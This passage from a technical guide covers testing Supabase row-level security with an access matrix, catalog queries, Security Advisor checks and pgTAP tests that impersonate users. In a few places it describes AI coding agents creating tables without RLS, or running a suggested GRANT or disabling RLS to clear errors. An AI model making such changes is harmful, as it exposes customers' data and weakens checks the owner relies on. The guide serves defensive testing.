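| Member of another workspace | Ben | `authenticated` | Admin of his own workspace |
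| Member | Cara | `authenticated` | Member of Ada's workspace |
| Workspace admin | Ada | `authenticated` | Admin of her workspace |

Four of the five share a Postgres role, so a suite with one test user per role would not test Dan and Ada separately. The visitor needs separate tests because a request without a session can succeed where a signed-in one fails, as the Linkable retest showed.

Dan and Ben are both outsiders to Ada's workspace, but different mistakes let them in. Dan gets in if a policy allows any signed-in user. The faulty policy above keeps him out but admits Ben, because it checks only whether the user belongs to some workspace. Ben is an admin in his own workspace because an ordinary member wouldn't expose a policy that checks for the admin role but not where the user holds it. In *authorization testing*, a description of its service, the security testing firm AppSec Labs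 asks clients for both kinds of account. It requests a freshly registered account if the app has open registration, and at least two accounts of equal rank that belong to different customers.

Dan's column shows how much protection a policy gives by requiring users to sign in. Supabase's *General configuration* lists a setting that lets new users sign up and another that makes them confirm their email address first. If sign-up is open, a policy that admits every signed-in user admits almost anyone, and without confirmation Dan can sign up with an email address that isn't his.

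Anonymous sign-in removes the sign-up form as well, since one call from the browser is enough to get a session. Supabase's *Security of Anonymous Sign-ins* argues that this doesn't reduce a project's security, because the policies for regular users also apply to anonymous ones. That is true if the policies already treat a signed-in user as a stranger. A team that relied on the confirmation email to keep throwaway accounts away from a table loses that protection, so Supabase's *Anonymous Sign-Ins* tells developers to review their policies before they enable the feature. It is off in the example app. In an app that uses it, anonymous users can go in Dan's column if they have the same rights as him. Otherwise, they are a sixth principal, which policies can recognise by the `is_anonymous` claim in the token.

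The trusted server stays out of the matrix because its secret key bypasses policies, so tests using that key would give the same results however bad the policies were. Flavio Copes' programming lesson *Test the denied paths* recommends testing such a server as a separate actor with its own expectations. Ada can list the server's jobs instead of its rights. In this app, it creates a profile when someone signs up, creates the first admin of a new workspace, and updates `plan` after a payment. For each job, she notes who may trigger it and what the server must check first, since a caller could send someone else's workspace ID. But if the server forwards a user's token along with the secret key, Supabase runs the request under that user's policies, and the matrix applies.

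### The matrix for the example app

Five principals, four operations and three tables give $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ cells. Each cell covers rows in Ada's workspace or, for `profiles`, Cara's own profile. "Own" means that the principal may act only on their own rows or, for inserts, create rows only in their own name.

| Table and operation | Visitor | Dan, new account | Ben, other workspace | Cara, member | Ada, admin |
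|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `documents`: read | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| `documents`: create | No | No | No | Own | Own |
| `documents`: update | No | No | No | Own | Yes |
| `documents`: delete | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| `members`: read | No | No | No | Own | Yes |
| `members`: create | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| `members`: update | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| `members`: delete | No | No | No | No | Yes |
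| `profiles`: read | No | No | No | Own | No |
| `profiles`: create | No | No | No | No | No |
| `profiles`: update | No | No | No | Own | No |
| `profiles`: delete | No | No | No | No | No |

For `documents`, the visitor, Dan and Ben account for 12 refusals, because none of the three may read, create, change or delete the workspace's documents. If they could create documents, a stranger could plant a fake invoice among Ada's files without being able to read any of them.

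Cara may read every document in the workspace, create documents in her own name and update her own, but she may not delete any, including her own. Ada may read, update and delete every document, and may create them, though not in Cara's name. That makes 7 allowed cells and 13 denied ones. The whole matrix has 14 allowed cells and 46 denied ones, so a tester who tries only the allowed actions would leave more than three-quarters of it untested.

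### What a yes or no can't hold

Some of Ada's rules depend on a column, on the new contents of a row, or on time. She can write each one down as a pair of actions, one that must succeed and a similar one that must fail:

| Rule | Must succeed | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Members edit only their own documents | Cara edits her document | Cara edits Ada's document |
| A new document belongs to its creator | Cara creates a document in her own name | Cara creates one in Ada's name |
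| Only an admin changes a document's owner, and only to another member | Ada takes over Cara's document | Cara gives hers to Ada, or Ada gives one to Ben |
| Nobody moves a document to another workspace | Ada edits a document's text | Ada moves it to a second workspace of hers |
| Users can't choose their own plan | Cara changes her `email` | Cara changes her `plan` |
| Rights end with membership | Cara reads her document | Cara tries again after Ada has removed her |

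The rule about `plan` needs more than a row policy. Supabase's *Column Level Security* shows how to revoke the right to update a whole table and grant it only for named columns. Draftbit's agent did this for the task app. Supabase nevertheless advises most users to avoid column privileges, partly because requests for all of a table's columns fail when a role may read only some of them. It recommends combining row policies with a separate table for user roles instead.

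Column grants also apply to a Postgres role, and Cara and Ada share one. Column grants therefore can't let admins see a member's email address but not their plan while letting members see both for themselves. *column-level security policies for application users*, a thread on a Postgres mailing list, describes the same limit for writers and publishers who edit the same posts, and uses a trigger to check their permissions.

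A rule that ends someone's access should say how soon it must end. The `documents` policy looks up membership, so Cara loses access on her next request after her membership ends. A policy that relied on her token could keep letting her in until the token expires, which takes an hour by default and up to a week if the project extends it. "Access ends when the membership ends" could therefore mean immediately or up to a week later, and Ada should specify which she wants. The test also needs to include Cara, to check whether a former member keeps control of the documents she wrote. Dan can't show this because, although he has no membership either, he owns no documents in the workspace.

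### Testing fewer cells as the app grows

An app with 20 tables and seven principals has 560 cells, before any conditions. A program can run that many tests quickly, but someone has to decide and review each answer, so people may be tempted to leave some out.

The usual first step is to merge equivalent principals. The matrix columns for the visitor, Dan and Ben are identical, with 36 refusals in 36 cells, but merging these three would be a mistake because a faulty policy can admit any one of them and refuse the other two. It is safer to merge two principals only if they have the same intended rights, the same Postgres role and the same kinds of rows in the tables that policies consult. Two ordinary members of Ada's workspace who both own documents meet that standard. Even then, merging them misses a rule that names one particular person, such as a policy left over from debugging that contains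 a developer's user ID.

Ada can instead test only the boundary in each row of the matrix, meaning the least privileged principal who may do something and the most privileged one who may not. For reading documents these are Cara and Ben, and for deleting them Ada and Cara. Ten of the 12 rows have such a pair, and the other two contain only refusals and need one cell each, so 22 cells replace 60. This shortcut assumes that each step from visitor to admin only adds rights, which was false at Linkable. Testing the visitor in every row as well covers that case and brings the total to 34 cells, but Dan still goes untested in most rows.

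Starting with the most sensitive tables finds the worst leaks first, though it doesn't reduce the total work. The most sensitive tables are those that hold personal data, passwords or payments, and those that policies use to decide access. For example, `members` holds little except ID numbers, but anyone who can insert a row there can join Ada's workspace and read everything in it.

Ada should keep anything she doesn't test in the matrix and mark it "not tested". When a client can't provide an account for some role, AppSec Labs likewise reports that part as untested instead of assuming it is sound. Duarte and colleagues found that choosing what to check without recording the choices can miss many flaws. They gave an AI agent the code of 25 web applications with 30 known access flaws and let it choose where to look, and it found three of them. Their own system, using the same model, listed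 every route before checking them one at a time, and found 19.

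## Listing what is reachable and running automatic checks

Ada's matrix covers the three tables she knows about, but her database may contain others. Suppose she asked the AI agent for a way to invite colleagues, and it added this table:

```sql
create table invites (
  workspace_id uuid,
  email        text,
  token        text    -- anyone who opens a link with this token joins
);
```

The agent also wrote a policy that lets workspace admins read the invites, but it did not enable RLS, so Postgres ignores the policy. A stranger can download every token and use one to join Ada's workspace.

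Experienced developers overlook such tables too. In *I scanned my own Supabase project and found 17 tables*, Perufitlife describes running two products on Supabase for over a year and assuming every table had RLS. A 250-line script that queried the database's catalogs found 17 tables that anyone could read with the anon key.

### The inventory

Postgres keeps its own record of every table, grant and policy in system catalogs. This query lists what the two client roles can use in the `public` schema:

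```sql
select c.relname as object, c.relkind as kind, r.rolname as role,
  (select string_agg(left(p, 1), '' order by p)
   from unnest(array['delete','insert','select','truncate','update']) as p
   where case when p in ('delete', 'truncate')
              then has_table_privilege(r.rolname, c.oid, p)
              else has_any_column_privilege(r.rolname, c.oid, p)
         end) as grants,
  c.relrowsecurity as rls,
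  (select string_agg(lower(left(cmd, 1)), '' order by cmd)
   from pg_policies
   where schemaname = 'public' and tablename = c.relname
     and roles && array[r.rolname, 'public']) as policies
from pg_class c
join pg_roles r on r.rolname in ('anon', 'authenticated')
where c.relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace
  and c.relkind in ('r', 'p', 'v', 'm', 'f')
order by object, role;
```

Ada can run it in the dashboard's SQL editor. It reads only the catalogs, so it doesn't matter that the editor's role bypasses policies. If her project has the old default grants, the output looks like this:

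```
 object    | kind | role          | grants | rls | policies
-----------+------+---------------+--------+-----+----------
 documents | r    | anon          | distu  | t   |
 documents | r    | authenticated | distu  | t   | disu
 invites   | r    | anon          | distu  | f   |
 invites   | r    | authenticated | distu  | f   | s
 members   | r    | anon          | distu  | t   |
 members   | r    | authenticated | distu  | t   | disu
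 profiles  | r    | anon          | distu  | t   |
 profiles  | r    | authenticated | distu  | t   | su
```

The letters stand for delete, insert, select, truncate and update. An `a` under `policies` would mean a policy for all commands. `invites` is the only table with grants and no RLS. The `s` in its second row is the policy that Postgres ignores.

The `anon` rows for the other three tables show that RLS is on and no policy applies to `anon`, so visitors get nothing, as the matrix requires. A letter in that column would mean that some policy applies to people without a session, which is one possible explanation of the Linkable retest. Such a letter doesn't always mean there is a leak, because a policy that names no role also applies to `anon`, and its condition may still refuse every visitor.

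The `grants` column includes grants that cover only some of a table's columns. `profiles` would show a `u` even if users could update only `email`, so Ada has to look up the column grants separately.

Views (`v`), materialized views (`m`) and foreign tables (`f`) need different treatment because they can't have RLS of their own. An ordinary view runs with its owner's rights unless its `security_invoker` option is on. A materialized view stores a copy of a query's results, and a foreign table gives access to data stored in another system. Both show every row to any role that may read them.

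A second query covers functions:

```sql
select p.oid::regprocedure as function,
       has_function_privilege('anon', p.oid, 'execute') as anon,
       has_function_privilege('authenticated', p.oid, 'execute') as signed_in,
       p.prosecdef as owner_rights
from pg_proc p
where p.pronamespace = 'public'::regnamespace
  and p.prorettype <> 'trigger'::regtype;
```

Postgres lets every role call a new function until someone revokes that right, so this list is often longer than expected. It would include a function like `get_gemini_api_key`, which Palmer found. Edge Functions run outside the database and don't appear in the list, so Ada has to list them from the dashboard.

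Supabase stores files in storage buckets, which work like folders. The query `select id, public from storage.buckets` lists the buckets and shows which are public. Policies on the `storage.objects` table control access through the API, but anyone who knows the address of a file in a public bucket can download it regardless of those policies. According to Supabase's *Advisors*, a broad read policy on a public bucket also lets clients list its files, so they don't need to know the addresses beforehand.

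Finally, Ada should check the API settings to see which schemas the Data API exposes, and repeat the queries for any besides `public`. Everything on the lists then needs a row in the matrix. `invites` has no row, so she has to decide who may use it before anyone can test it.

### Supabase's change of default grants

Every row has the same grants because of Supabase's old default, which it is replacing with one that gives new tables no grants. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026), a changelog entry of 28 April, explains that people used to review each database change and enable RLS as they went. Now agents, scripts and AI platforms also create tables, often without anyone reviewing the change.

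Developers could choose this setting for new projects from 28 April. The general rollout began on 30 May, and Supabase (2026) expected it to take a few weeks. Supabase says more than once that old tables keep their grants when the change reaches existing projects on 30 October, although one line in the entry's timeline could suggest that they become unreachable.

It is unclear whether the October step happened on time. Supabase (2026) still gave 30 October in its changelog that month and listed no postponement. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, has no entry up to 13 November that confirms or delays it. Ada can check her own project by creating a table and immediately discarding it:

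```sql
begin;
create table public.grant_check (id int);
select has_table_privilege('anon', 'public.grant_check', 'select')   as can_read,
       has_table_privilege('anon', 'public.grant_check', 'truncate') as can_truncate;
rollback;
```

If `can_read` is true, the old default still applies to tables that her role creates. `can_truncate` may be true even if `can_read` is false, because the old default also granted truncate, and the statements Supabase published for owners who want to switch early revoke only select, insert, update and delete.

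The new default would have protected `invites` as long as nobody needed that table in the browser. It does much less for tables that the app queries from there. The app can't use `documents` without a grant to `authenticated`, so the generator has to add one, and after that only RLS and its policies separate one workspace from another. Moltbook's tables would have needed grants too, so the new default alone wouldn't have made that site safe.

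The error message for a missing grant creates a new risk because it includes a hint with the exact SQL that would remove the error. Supabase presents this as a benefit because an AI agent can then correct itself. Suppose a colleague opens an invite link before signing in. The page looks up the token as `anon`, the request fails, and the error includes the hint `GRANT SELECT ON public.invites TO anon;`. If the agent runs that statement, the link works, but every visitor can now read every token because RLS is still off. A function that takes one token and returns one invite would be safer.

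An agent could also follow Supabase's instructions for undoing the change, which grant all four operations on all tables in `public` to all three roles. Supabase tells owners to revoke access to private tables again afterwards, and skipping that step reopens tables that were closed on purpose. A table-wide update grant also overrides a grant limited to certain columns, so Cara could change her `plan` again.

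### When local and hosted grants differ

Developers often run their tests on a local copy of the database, which Supabase's command-line tool (CLI) creates. The CLI has its own setting for default grants, `auto_expose_new_tables`. A code change from 10 June reversed the setting's default, according to a description reproduced by Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks test coverage. If a project doesn't set the option, new local tables now get no grants for client roles. Setting it to `true` restored the old behaviour with a warning, and Supabase planned to remove the option on 30 October.

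The local and hosted databases can therefore have different grants. If the CLI is current but the hosted project still has the old default, a local test that tries to read `invites` as a stranger passes because the grant is missing locally, even though the hosted table is open. Having open grants only on the developer's machine does less harm, because the hosted app fails with an error that someone will notice.

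The remedy is to set the grants explicitly in the migration, the SQL file that creates the table, so that neither default matters:

```sql
revoke all on table invites from anon, authenticated;
grant select, insert, delete on table invites to authenticated;
alter table invites enable row level security;
```

The migration also has to reach the hosted database. According to Releasebot's notes on version 3 of the CLI, released on 2 November, `supabase db push` now updates the local database unless the command includes `--remote`. If an automated job starts a local database and still uses the old command, it succeeds without changing the hosted project. RLS on `invites` could then appear to be enabled while the live table stayed open, so Ada should run the inventory on the hosted database as well.

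### The Security Advisor

Supabase runs a similar inspection through its Security Advisor, which checks a project's structure with Splinter, an open-source linter that searches for known patterns of mistakes. Organization owners get the findings in a weekly email (Supabase, 2026), and AI agents can fetch them too.

These checks matter most for RLS. For each check, the last column gives a fault it misses, though another check may catch it.

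| Check | Level | What triggers it | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0013 | Error | A table in `public` without RLS | `invites` | `documents` with a policy that doesn't compare workspaces |
| 0007 | Info | Policies on a table without RLS | `invites`, which has a read policy | `invites` with no policy at all |
| 0008 | Info | RLS without any policy | `documents` just after Ada enables RLS | `documents` with only a read policy, so members can't create any |
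| 0006 | Warning | Several permissive policies on one table | A debugging policy left beside the membership policy | The same two conditions joined by `or` in one policy |
| 0024 | Warning | A condition that is always true | `using (true)` on `profiles` | `using ((select auth.uid()) is not null)`, which admits Dan |
| 0015 | Error | A policy that reads `user_metadata` | An admin flag in `user_metadata` | An admin flag in a table column that users can edit |
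| 0010 | Error | A view that runs with its owner's rights | A view of all documents without `security_invoker` | The same view with that option, over a table whose policy is too broad |
| 0023 | Error | A table without RLS whose column names suggest secrets | `invites`, because of `token` | A table of email and home addresses |

None of these eight checks would report the faulty policy that lets Ben read every document because he belongs to some workspace. RLS is on, the table has a single read policy, and that policy's condition isn't always true, so the advisor could show no findings for `documents` even if every customer could read every other customer's files.

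Owners who look only at errors would miss some serious findings. A policy with `using (true)` can expose as much as a table without RLS, but Supabase rates it a warning. It also gives only a warning for materialized views and foreign tables that clients can read. Anonymous sign-ins get only an "info" finding, although they can give any visitor the rights of a signed-in user.

The advice that comes with a finding also needs checking. To illustrate check 0006, Supabase describes a company where employees should see data only about colleagues who are in their own department and below their own grade. Two separate policies allow too much, because Postgres joins them with "or". Supabase suggests merging them, but its merged policy still joins the conditions with `or`, and it also reverses the comparison of grades:

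```sql
using (
  department = current_user_department()
  or grade_level >= current_user_grade_level()
)
```

Employees can now see everyone in their department, plus everyone in the company at their own grade or higher. The warning disappears because only one policy is left. The correct condition needs `and`, and `<` instead of `>=`. An agent told to clear all warnings might well copy the example.

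Neon's *Data API Advisors*, which covers databases hosted by Neon, has a check of the same name that also rates a table without RLS as an error. pgrls, an open-source linter with 44 rules, examines the logic of policies more closely, looking for problems such as inverted checks and missing WITH CHECK clauses. It might flag a condition that admits only people who haven't signed in, but it can't determine which customers should see which rows.

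### A test for the whole schema

The advisor reports a problem after somebody has created it. A test can stop the change before it reaches the hosted database. This one uses pgTAP, a unit-testing extension for Postgres whose tests are written in SQL:

```sql
begin;
select plan(1);

select is_empty(
  $$
    select schemaname, tablename
    from pg_tables
    where schemaname in ('public')   -- add every exposed schema
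      and not rowsecurity
  $$,
  'Every table in an exposed schema has RLS'
);

select * from finish();
rollback;
```

The test passes if the query returns no rows. In Ada's database it fails and prints `(public,invites)`. After she enables RLS on that table, the test passes. It will fail again if an agent adds another table without RLS or turns RLS off to fix a list that appears empty.

The query ignores grants because they can differ between environments. The CLI adds no grants on a developer's machine, but a hosted project may still add them. If the query skipped tables that clients have no grant for, it could pass locally and miss a table that clients can reach in the hosted project. Requiring RLS on a table that no client can reach has almost no downside.

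Supabase's *Advanced pgTAP Testing* does the same job in one line, `select tests.rls_enabled('public')`, using a community-maintained package of test helpers. The package has other uses, but it has to be downloaded into the test database first.

Owners can also use Supabase's dashboard to set up a Postgres event trigger, a function that runs after a command such as `create table`. The trigger enables RLS on each new table, whichever tool created it, so the table starts closed. The test is still useful because the trigger doesn't enable RLS on older tables.

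### Lovable's scan

The `invites` table also shows why Palmer objected to Lovable's first security scan. By his account, the scan checked only whether a table had a policy. `invites` has one, so the table would have passed even though anyone could access it.

The same mistake appears in advice written for security teams. *CVE-2025–48757*, an article by Pluto Security, which sells protection for AI app builders, offers a query for finding "tables without RLS", but the query lists tables without policies. It leaves out `invites` and includes tables that clients can't read at all because they have RLS and no policy.

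Pluto says Lovable's scan uses Supabase's advisor to detect missing policies. If so, the scan should now catch more than Palmer described, since the advisor checks whether RLS is on. But Pluto also warns against trusting the scan blindly, because in the company's experience it often makes mistakes or suggests rules that are too permissive. Pluto, which has a product to sell, gives no figures.

An owner can test the scan, or any AI reviewer, by planting known faults in a copy of the project that contains no real data. For example, Ada could leave RLS off on `invites`, put `using (true)` on `profiles`, and remove the workspace comparison from the policy on `documents`. A reviewer that reports only the first two is checking structure, so its approval is weak evidence that Ben can't read Ada's files.

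### Why a structural check can't know intent

Supabase's guide to pgTAP includes an example app with a table called `profiles` and this policy:

```sql
create policy "Public profiles are viewable by everyone"
on public.profiles for select using (true);
```

The table holds a username, a full name and a short biography. The policy is correct there because readers of the publishing platform may want to know who wrote a post. Ada's `profiles` table holds email addresses and what each customer pays for. If an agent copied the policy into her app, any visitor with a grant could download her customer list.

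The two databases would have the same table name, policy and RLS status. A linter could flag a column called `email` as a possible problem, but it couldn't confirm one. Supabase accepts that `using (true)` can be right for blog posts and product catalogues, and suggests that owners record the reason in a comment or suppress the warning for that table.

A structural check becomes more useful if it starts from the matrix. The visitor's column in Ada's matrix contains only refusals, so she can require that no permissive policy in `public` applies to visitors:

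```sql
select is_empty(
  $$
    select tablename, policyname, cmd
    from pg_policies
    where schemaname = 'public'
      and permissive = 'PERMISSIVE'
      and roles && array['anon', 'public']::name[]
  $$,
  'No policy applies to visitors'
);
```

This test would reject the copied policy. It would also reject a harmless policy that compares user IDs but doesn't specify a role, though adding `to authenticated` would let that policy pass. In an app with a public blog, the query would exclude the blog's read policy by name, and anyone opening another table to visitors would have to add an exception that a reviewer can see.

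The same approach can't distinguish Ben's access from Cara's. Both use the role `authenticated`, so the same grants and policies in the catalogs apply to both. The difference between them is in the rows of `members`, so someone has to run a query as Ben to find out what he can read.

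## Writing pgTAP tests that impersonate each user

A test can run a query as Ben through a privileged connection that sets his Postgres role and JWT claims, without his password or a browser. PostgREST calls its own role switch "user impersonation", and in a test the term also includes setting the JWT claims.

The schema-wide check for RLS used one function from pgTAP, a large collection of testing functions written mainly in Postgres's own procedural language and now at version 1.3.5. Each assertion is a function call that prints a line such as `ok 3 - Cara creates a document in her own name`. The program `pg_prove` runs the test files, collects these lines and reports any failures. In a Supabase project, `supabase test new documents_rls.test` creates an empty test file, and `supabase test db` runs all the test files against the local database.

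### A complete file for `documents`

The file assumes that a migration has set the grants explicitly, so that the tests don't depend on anyone's default:

```sql
revoke all on documents, members from anon, authenticated;
grant select, insert, update, delete
  on documents, members to authenticated;
```

It also assumes that `documents` has policies for all four commands. Their exact text doesn't matter here, because the expected results come from Ada's access matrix. The four users' initials are valid hexadecimal digits, so Ada's ID is all `a`s, Ben's is all `b`s, and so on.

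```sql
begin;
create extension if not exists pgtap with schema extensions;
select plan(14);

-- Test data, inserted as the privileged role that runs the file
insert into auth.users (id, email) values
  ('aaaaaaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaaaaaaaaaa', 'ada@test.com'),
  ('bbbbbbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbbbbbbbbbb', 'ben@test.com'),
  ('cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc', 'cara@test.com'),
  ('dddddddd-dddd-dddd-dddd-dddddddddddd', 'dan@test.com');

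insert into members (workspace_id, user_id, role) values
  ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
   'aaaaaaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaaaaaaaaaa', 'admin'),
  ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
   'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc', 'member'),
  ('22222222-2222-2222-2222-222222222222',
   'bbbbbbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbbbbbbbbbb', 'admin');

insert into documents (workspace_id, owner_id, body) values
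  ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
   'aaaaaaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaaaaaaaaaa', 'ada-doc'),
  ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
   'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc', 'cara-doc'),
  ('22222222-2222-2222-2222-222222222222',
   'bbbbbbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbbbbbbbbbb', 'ben-doc');

-- Cara, a member of Ada's workspace
set local role authenticated;
set local request.jwt.claims =
  '{"sub": "cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc", "role": "authenticated"}';

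select is(auth.uid(), 'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc'::uuid,
  'The current user is Cara');

select results_eq(
  $$ select body from documents order by body $$,
  array['ada-doc', 'cara-doc'],
  'Cara reads the documents in her workspace and no others');

select lives_ok(
  $$ insert into documents (workspace_id, owner_id, body) values
     ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
      'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc', 'cara-new') $$,
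  'Cara creates a document in her own name');

select throws_ok(
  $$ insert into documents (workspace_id, owner_id, body) values
     ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
      'aaaaaaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaaaaaaaaaa', 'forged') $$,
  '42501',
  'new row violates row-level security policy for table "documents"',
  'Cara cannot create a document in Ada''s name');

select results_eq(
  $$ update documents set body = 'cara-edit'
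     where body = 'cara-doc' returning body $$,
  array['cara-edit'],
  'Cara edits her own document');

select is_empty(
  $$ update documents set body = 'hacked'
     where body = 'ada-doc' returning id $$,
  'Cara cannot edit Ada''s document');

select is_empty(
  $$ delete from documents where body = 'cara-edit' returning id $$,
  'Cara cannot delete a document, even her own');

-- Ben, an admin of another workspace
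set local request.jwt.claims =
  '{"sub": "bbbbbbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbbbbbbbbbb", "role": "authenticated"}';

select results_eq(
  $$ select body from documents $$,
  array['ben-doc'],
  'Ben reads his own workspace''s document and no others');

select throws_ok(
  $$ insert into documents (workspace_id, owner_id, body) values
     ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
      'bbbbbbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbbbbbbbbbb', 'planted') $$,
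  '42501',
  'new row violates row-level security policy for table "documents"',
  'Ben cannot create a document in Ada''s workspace');

-- Dan, who has just signed up
set local request.jwt.claims =
  '{"sub": "dddddddd-dddd-dddd-dddd-dddddddddddd", "role": "authenticated"}';

select is(auth.uid(), 'dddddddd-dddd-dddd-dddd-dddddddddddd'::uuid,
  'The current user is Dan');
select is_empty(
  $$ select body from documents $$,
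  'Dan reads no documents');

-- A visitor without a session
set local role anon;
set local request.jwt.claims = '{"role": "anon"}';

select throws_ok(
  $$ select body from documents $$,
  '42501',
  'permission denied for table documents',
  'A visitor has no grant to read documents');

-- Ada, the workspace's admin
set local role authenticated;
set local request.jwt.claims =
  '{"sub": "aaaaaaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaaaaaaaaaa", "role": "authenticated"}';

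select results_eq(
  $$ delete from documents where body = 'cara-edit' returning body $$,
  array['cara-edit'],
  'Ada deletes Cara''s document');

-- Back to the privileged role, which sees every row
reset role;

select results_eq(
  $$ select body from documents
     where workspace_id = '11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111'
     order by body $$,
  array['ada-doc', 'cara-new'],
  'Only the permitted changes took effect');

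select * from finish();
rollback;
```

### What each line does

`begin` opens a transaction and `rollback` discards everything in it, including the four users, so the file can run repeatedly. `create extension` loads pgTAP if the database doesn't have it yet. `plan(14)` sets the expected number of tests, so `pg_prove` can report a failure if an error stops the file partway through. `finish()` prints a warning if a different number of tests ran.

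The inserts run as `postgres`, which the policies don't restrict. The example's tables have no foreign keys to `auth.users`, so the policies would work without the four rows in that table. But most real apps, like the to-do app in Supabase's *Testing Overview*, do have such keys, and an insert that refers to a missing user fails.

The two `set local` lines do by hand what PostgREST does for a live request. The `role` claim is included only because a real token has one. It doesn't switch the Postgres role in a test, so the file has to set the role and the claims separately and keep them consistent. Cara and Ben have the same Postgres role, so switching from one to the other only requires changing the claims.

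`reset role` returns to the role that opened the connection but doesn't clear the claims, which are a separate setting. If Ada then sets Ben's claims but forgets to switch back to `authenticated`, Ben appears to read every document in the database.

### Why the settings are local

`SET LOCAL` lasts until the transaction ends, whether it commits or rolls back. A plain `SET` is also undone by a rollback, but according to PostgreSQL's manual it lasts until the end of the session if the transaction commits. The two behave the same in this file because it ends with `rollback`. A plain `SET` would leave the connection acting as Cara if somebody replaced `rollback` with `commit` to look at the data, or ran the `SET` outside a transaction.

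Outside a transaction, `SET LOCAL` produces a warning and has no other effect. If Ada pastes the file into a terminal one line at a time and leaves out `begin`, her queries still run as `postgres` and return every row.

Misspelled setting names are harder to notice because Postgres accepts almost any name containing a dot. In Answer Overflow's *auth.uid() NULL issue with RLS enabled*, a developer sets `request.jwt.claims.sub`, and `auth.uid()` returns null. Another developer, in Answer Overflow's *pgTap unit tests after implementing Custom Claims & Role-based Access Control (RBAC)*, sets `request.jwt.user_role`, but the app's function reads `user_role` from the claims, so the test doesn't work even though the app does. Most negative tests (those that pass only if the database refuses something) would pass for the wrong reason if the user ID were null, so the file checks `auth.uid()` before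 relying on an empty result.

There are also two correct ways to set the user ID. Older versions of PostgREST stored each claim in its own setting, such as `request.jwt.claim.sub`. Supabase's testing guide still uses that form in its example, although its troubleshooting advice names the JSON setting, `request.jwt.claims`. Supabase updated its functions, including `auth.uid()`, to accept both forms. Supabase's *Platform updates* (2021) shows the new version of `auth.role()`, which reads the old setting first and the JSON only if the old one is missing.

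So a leftover value in the old setting can override the new one. A login procedure on GitHub, meant for the SQL editor, stores the user ID only in the old setting and uses plain `set`. If Ada uses it to log in as Cara and then sets Ben's ID in `request.jwt.claims` on the same connection, the database may well still treat her as Cara. It is best to use only the JSON form throughout a test suite.

### A visitor without a session

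To impersonate a visitor, the file changes the role to `anon` and replaces the claims with `{"role": "anon"}`, which has no `sub`. An empty string is riskier because it isn't valid JSON, and an app function that parses the claims might fail on it.

If the file changed only the role, Dan's claims would remain and the visitor would have Dan's user ID, which never happens in a real request. This can make a test fail when the policy is correct. A policy that compares `owner_id` with `auth.uid()` but names no role would show this visitor any documents the previous user owned, and somebody might then rewrite the policy unnecessarily.

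A leftover user ID can also hide a real leak. An inverted access check, like the one reported in the exam app, blocks the simulated visitor because of the leftover ID, so the test passes even though a real visitor, who has no user ID, would get in.

In this file the missing grant stops the visitor before any policy applies, so the visitor test checks the grant and not the policies. Ada's hosted project may still have the old grants, in which case only the policies protect it. She can test them by restoring the grant inside the transaction, for instance just before the final `reset role`:

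```sql
reset role;
grant select on documents to anon;   -- the rollback undoes this
set local role anon;
set local request.jwt.claims = '{"role": "anon"}';

select is(auth.uid(), null::uuid, 'The visitor has no user ID');
select is_empty(
  $$ select body from documents $$,
  'Even with a grant, a visitor reads no documents');
```

The plan then needs to be 16.

### How a refusal appears in SQL

A policy's USING condition usually filters out disallowed rows silently, while its WITH CHECK condition raises an error. The PostgreSQL manual now shows which of the two happens in each case, a clarification Rasheed added in November 2025 for all supported versions.

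| Attempt | What refuses it | Result | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read forbidden rows | USING of the read policies | The rows are missing, without an error | `is_empty`, or `results_eq` with the permitted rows |
| Update or delete a forbidden row | USING | No row changes, without an error | `is_empty` on a statement with RETURNING |
| Insert a forbidden row | WITH CHECK | 42501, `new row violates row-level security policy for table "documents"` | `throws_ok` |
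| Update a permitted row to a forbidden state | WITH CHECK, or USING if there is none | The same error | `throws_ok` |
| Insert a row with RETURNING that the user can't read | USING of the read policies | The same error | `throws_ok` |
| Upsert over a forbidden row | USING | 42501, with "(USING expression)" in the message | `throws_ok` |
| Anything without a grant | The grant check | 42501, `permission denied for table documents` | `throws_ok` |

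A missing grant and a policy violation both raise error code 42501, so a test needs to check the message to tell them apart. If the local database lacked the grants to `authenticated`, a test that expects only the code when Cara forges a document would pass, even though Postgres never reached the policy. The test in this file also checks the message, so it would fail and print the message it caught and the one it expected.

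The message also names a table, but not always the one in the query. If Cara has no grant on `members`, which the read policy queries, her query on `documents` fails with `permission denied for table members`. That error indicates a broken setup, not a successful refusal. A missing grant can also be the intended protection. If Ada uses column grants to stop Cara from changing her `plan`, the test should expect `permission denied for table profiles`.

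When a restrictive policy refuses a row, Postgres includes the policy's name in the error message. Ada has to copy that version of the message into the test if she expects that refusal.

#### When a statement also needs read access

A row inserted with RETURNING must also satisfy the read policies, because Postgres has to return it. Suppose the insert policy checks that `owner_id` is the current user but doesn't check that the user belongs to the workspace. Ben can then add a document to Ada's workspace with a plain insert. If his test adds `returning id`, Postgres raises the usual row-level security error because he can't read the new row, and the test passes even though the insert policy is wrong. The test file therefore omits RETURNING from inserts that should fail.

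The same rule can make a permitted insert fail. If Ada adds a form that lets outsiders send documents to her workspace, a plain insert works, but the request fails if the browser code also tries to read the stored row back. The error message identifies the new row as the problem, so a developer may check the insert policy when the read policy caused the failure.

Read policies also apply to updates and deletes with a WHERE clause, so testing the update or delete policy with such a query requires a user who can read the row. If Ben tries to update Ada's document by looking it up by its text, the update finds nothing, even if the update policy is `using (true)`, because the read policy hides the document from him. Cara can read Ada's document, so her failed edit does test the update policy.

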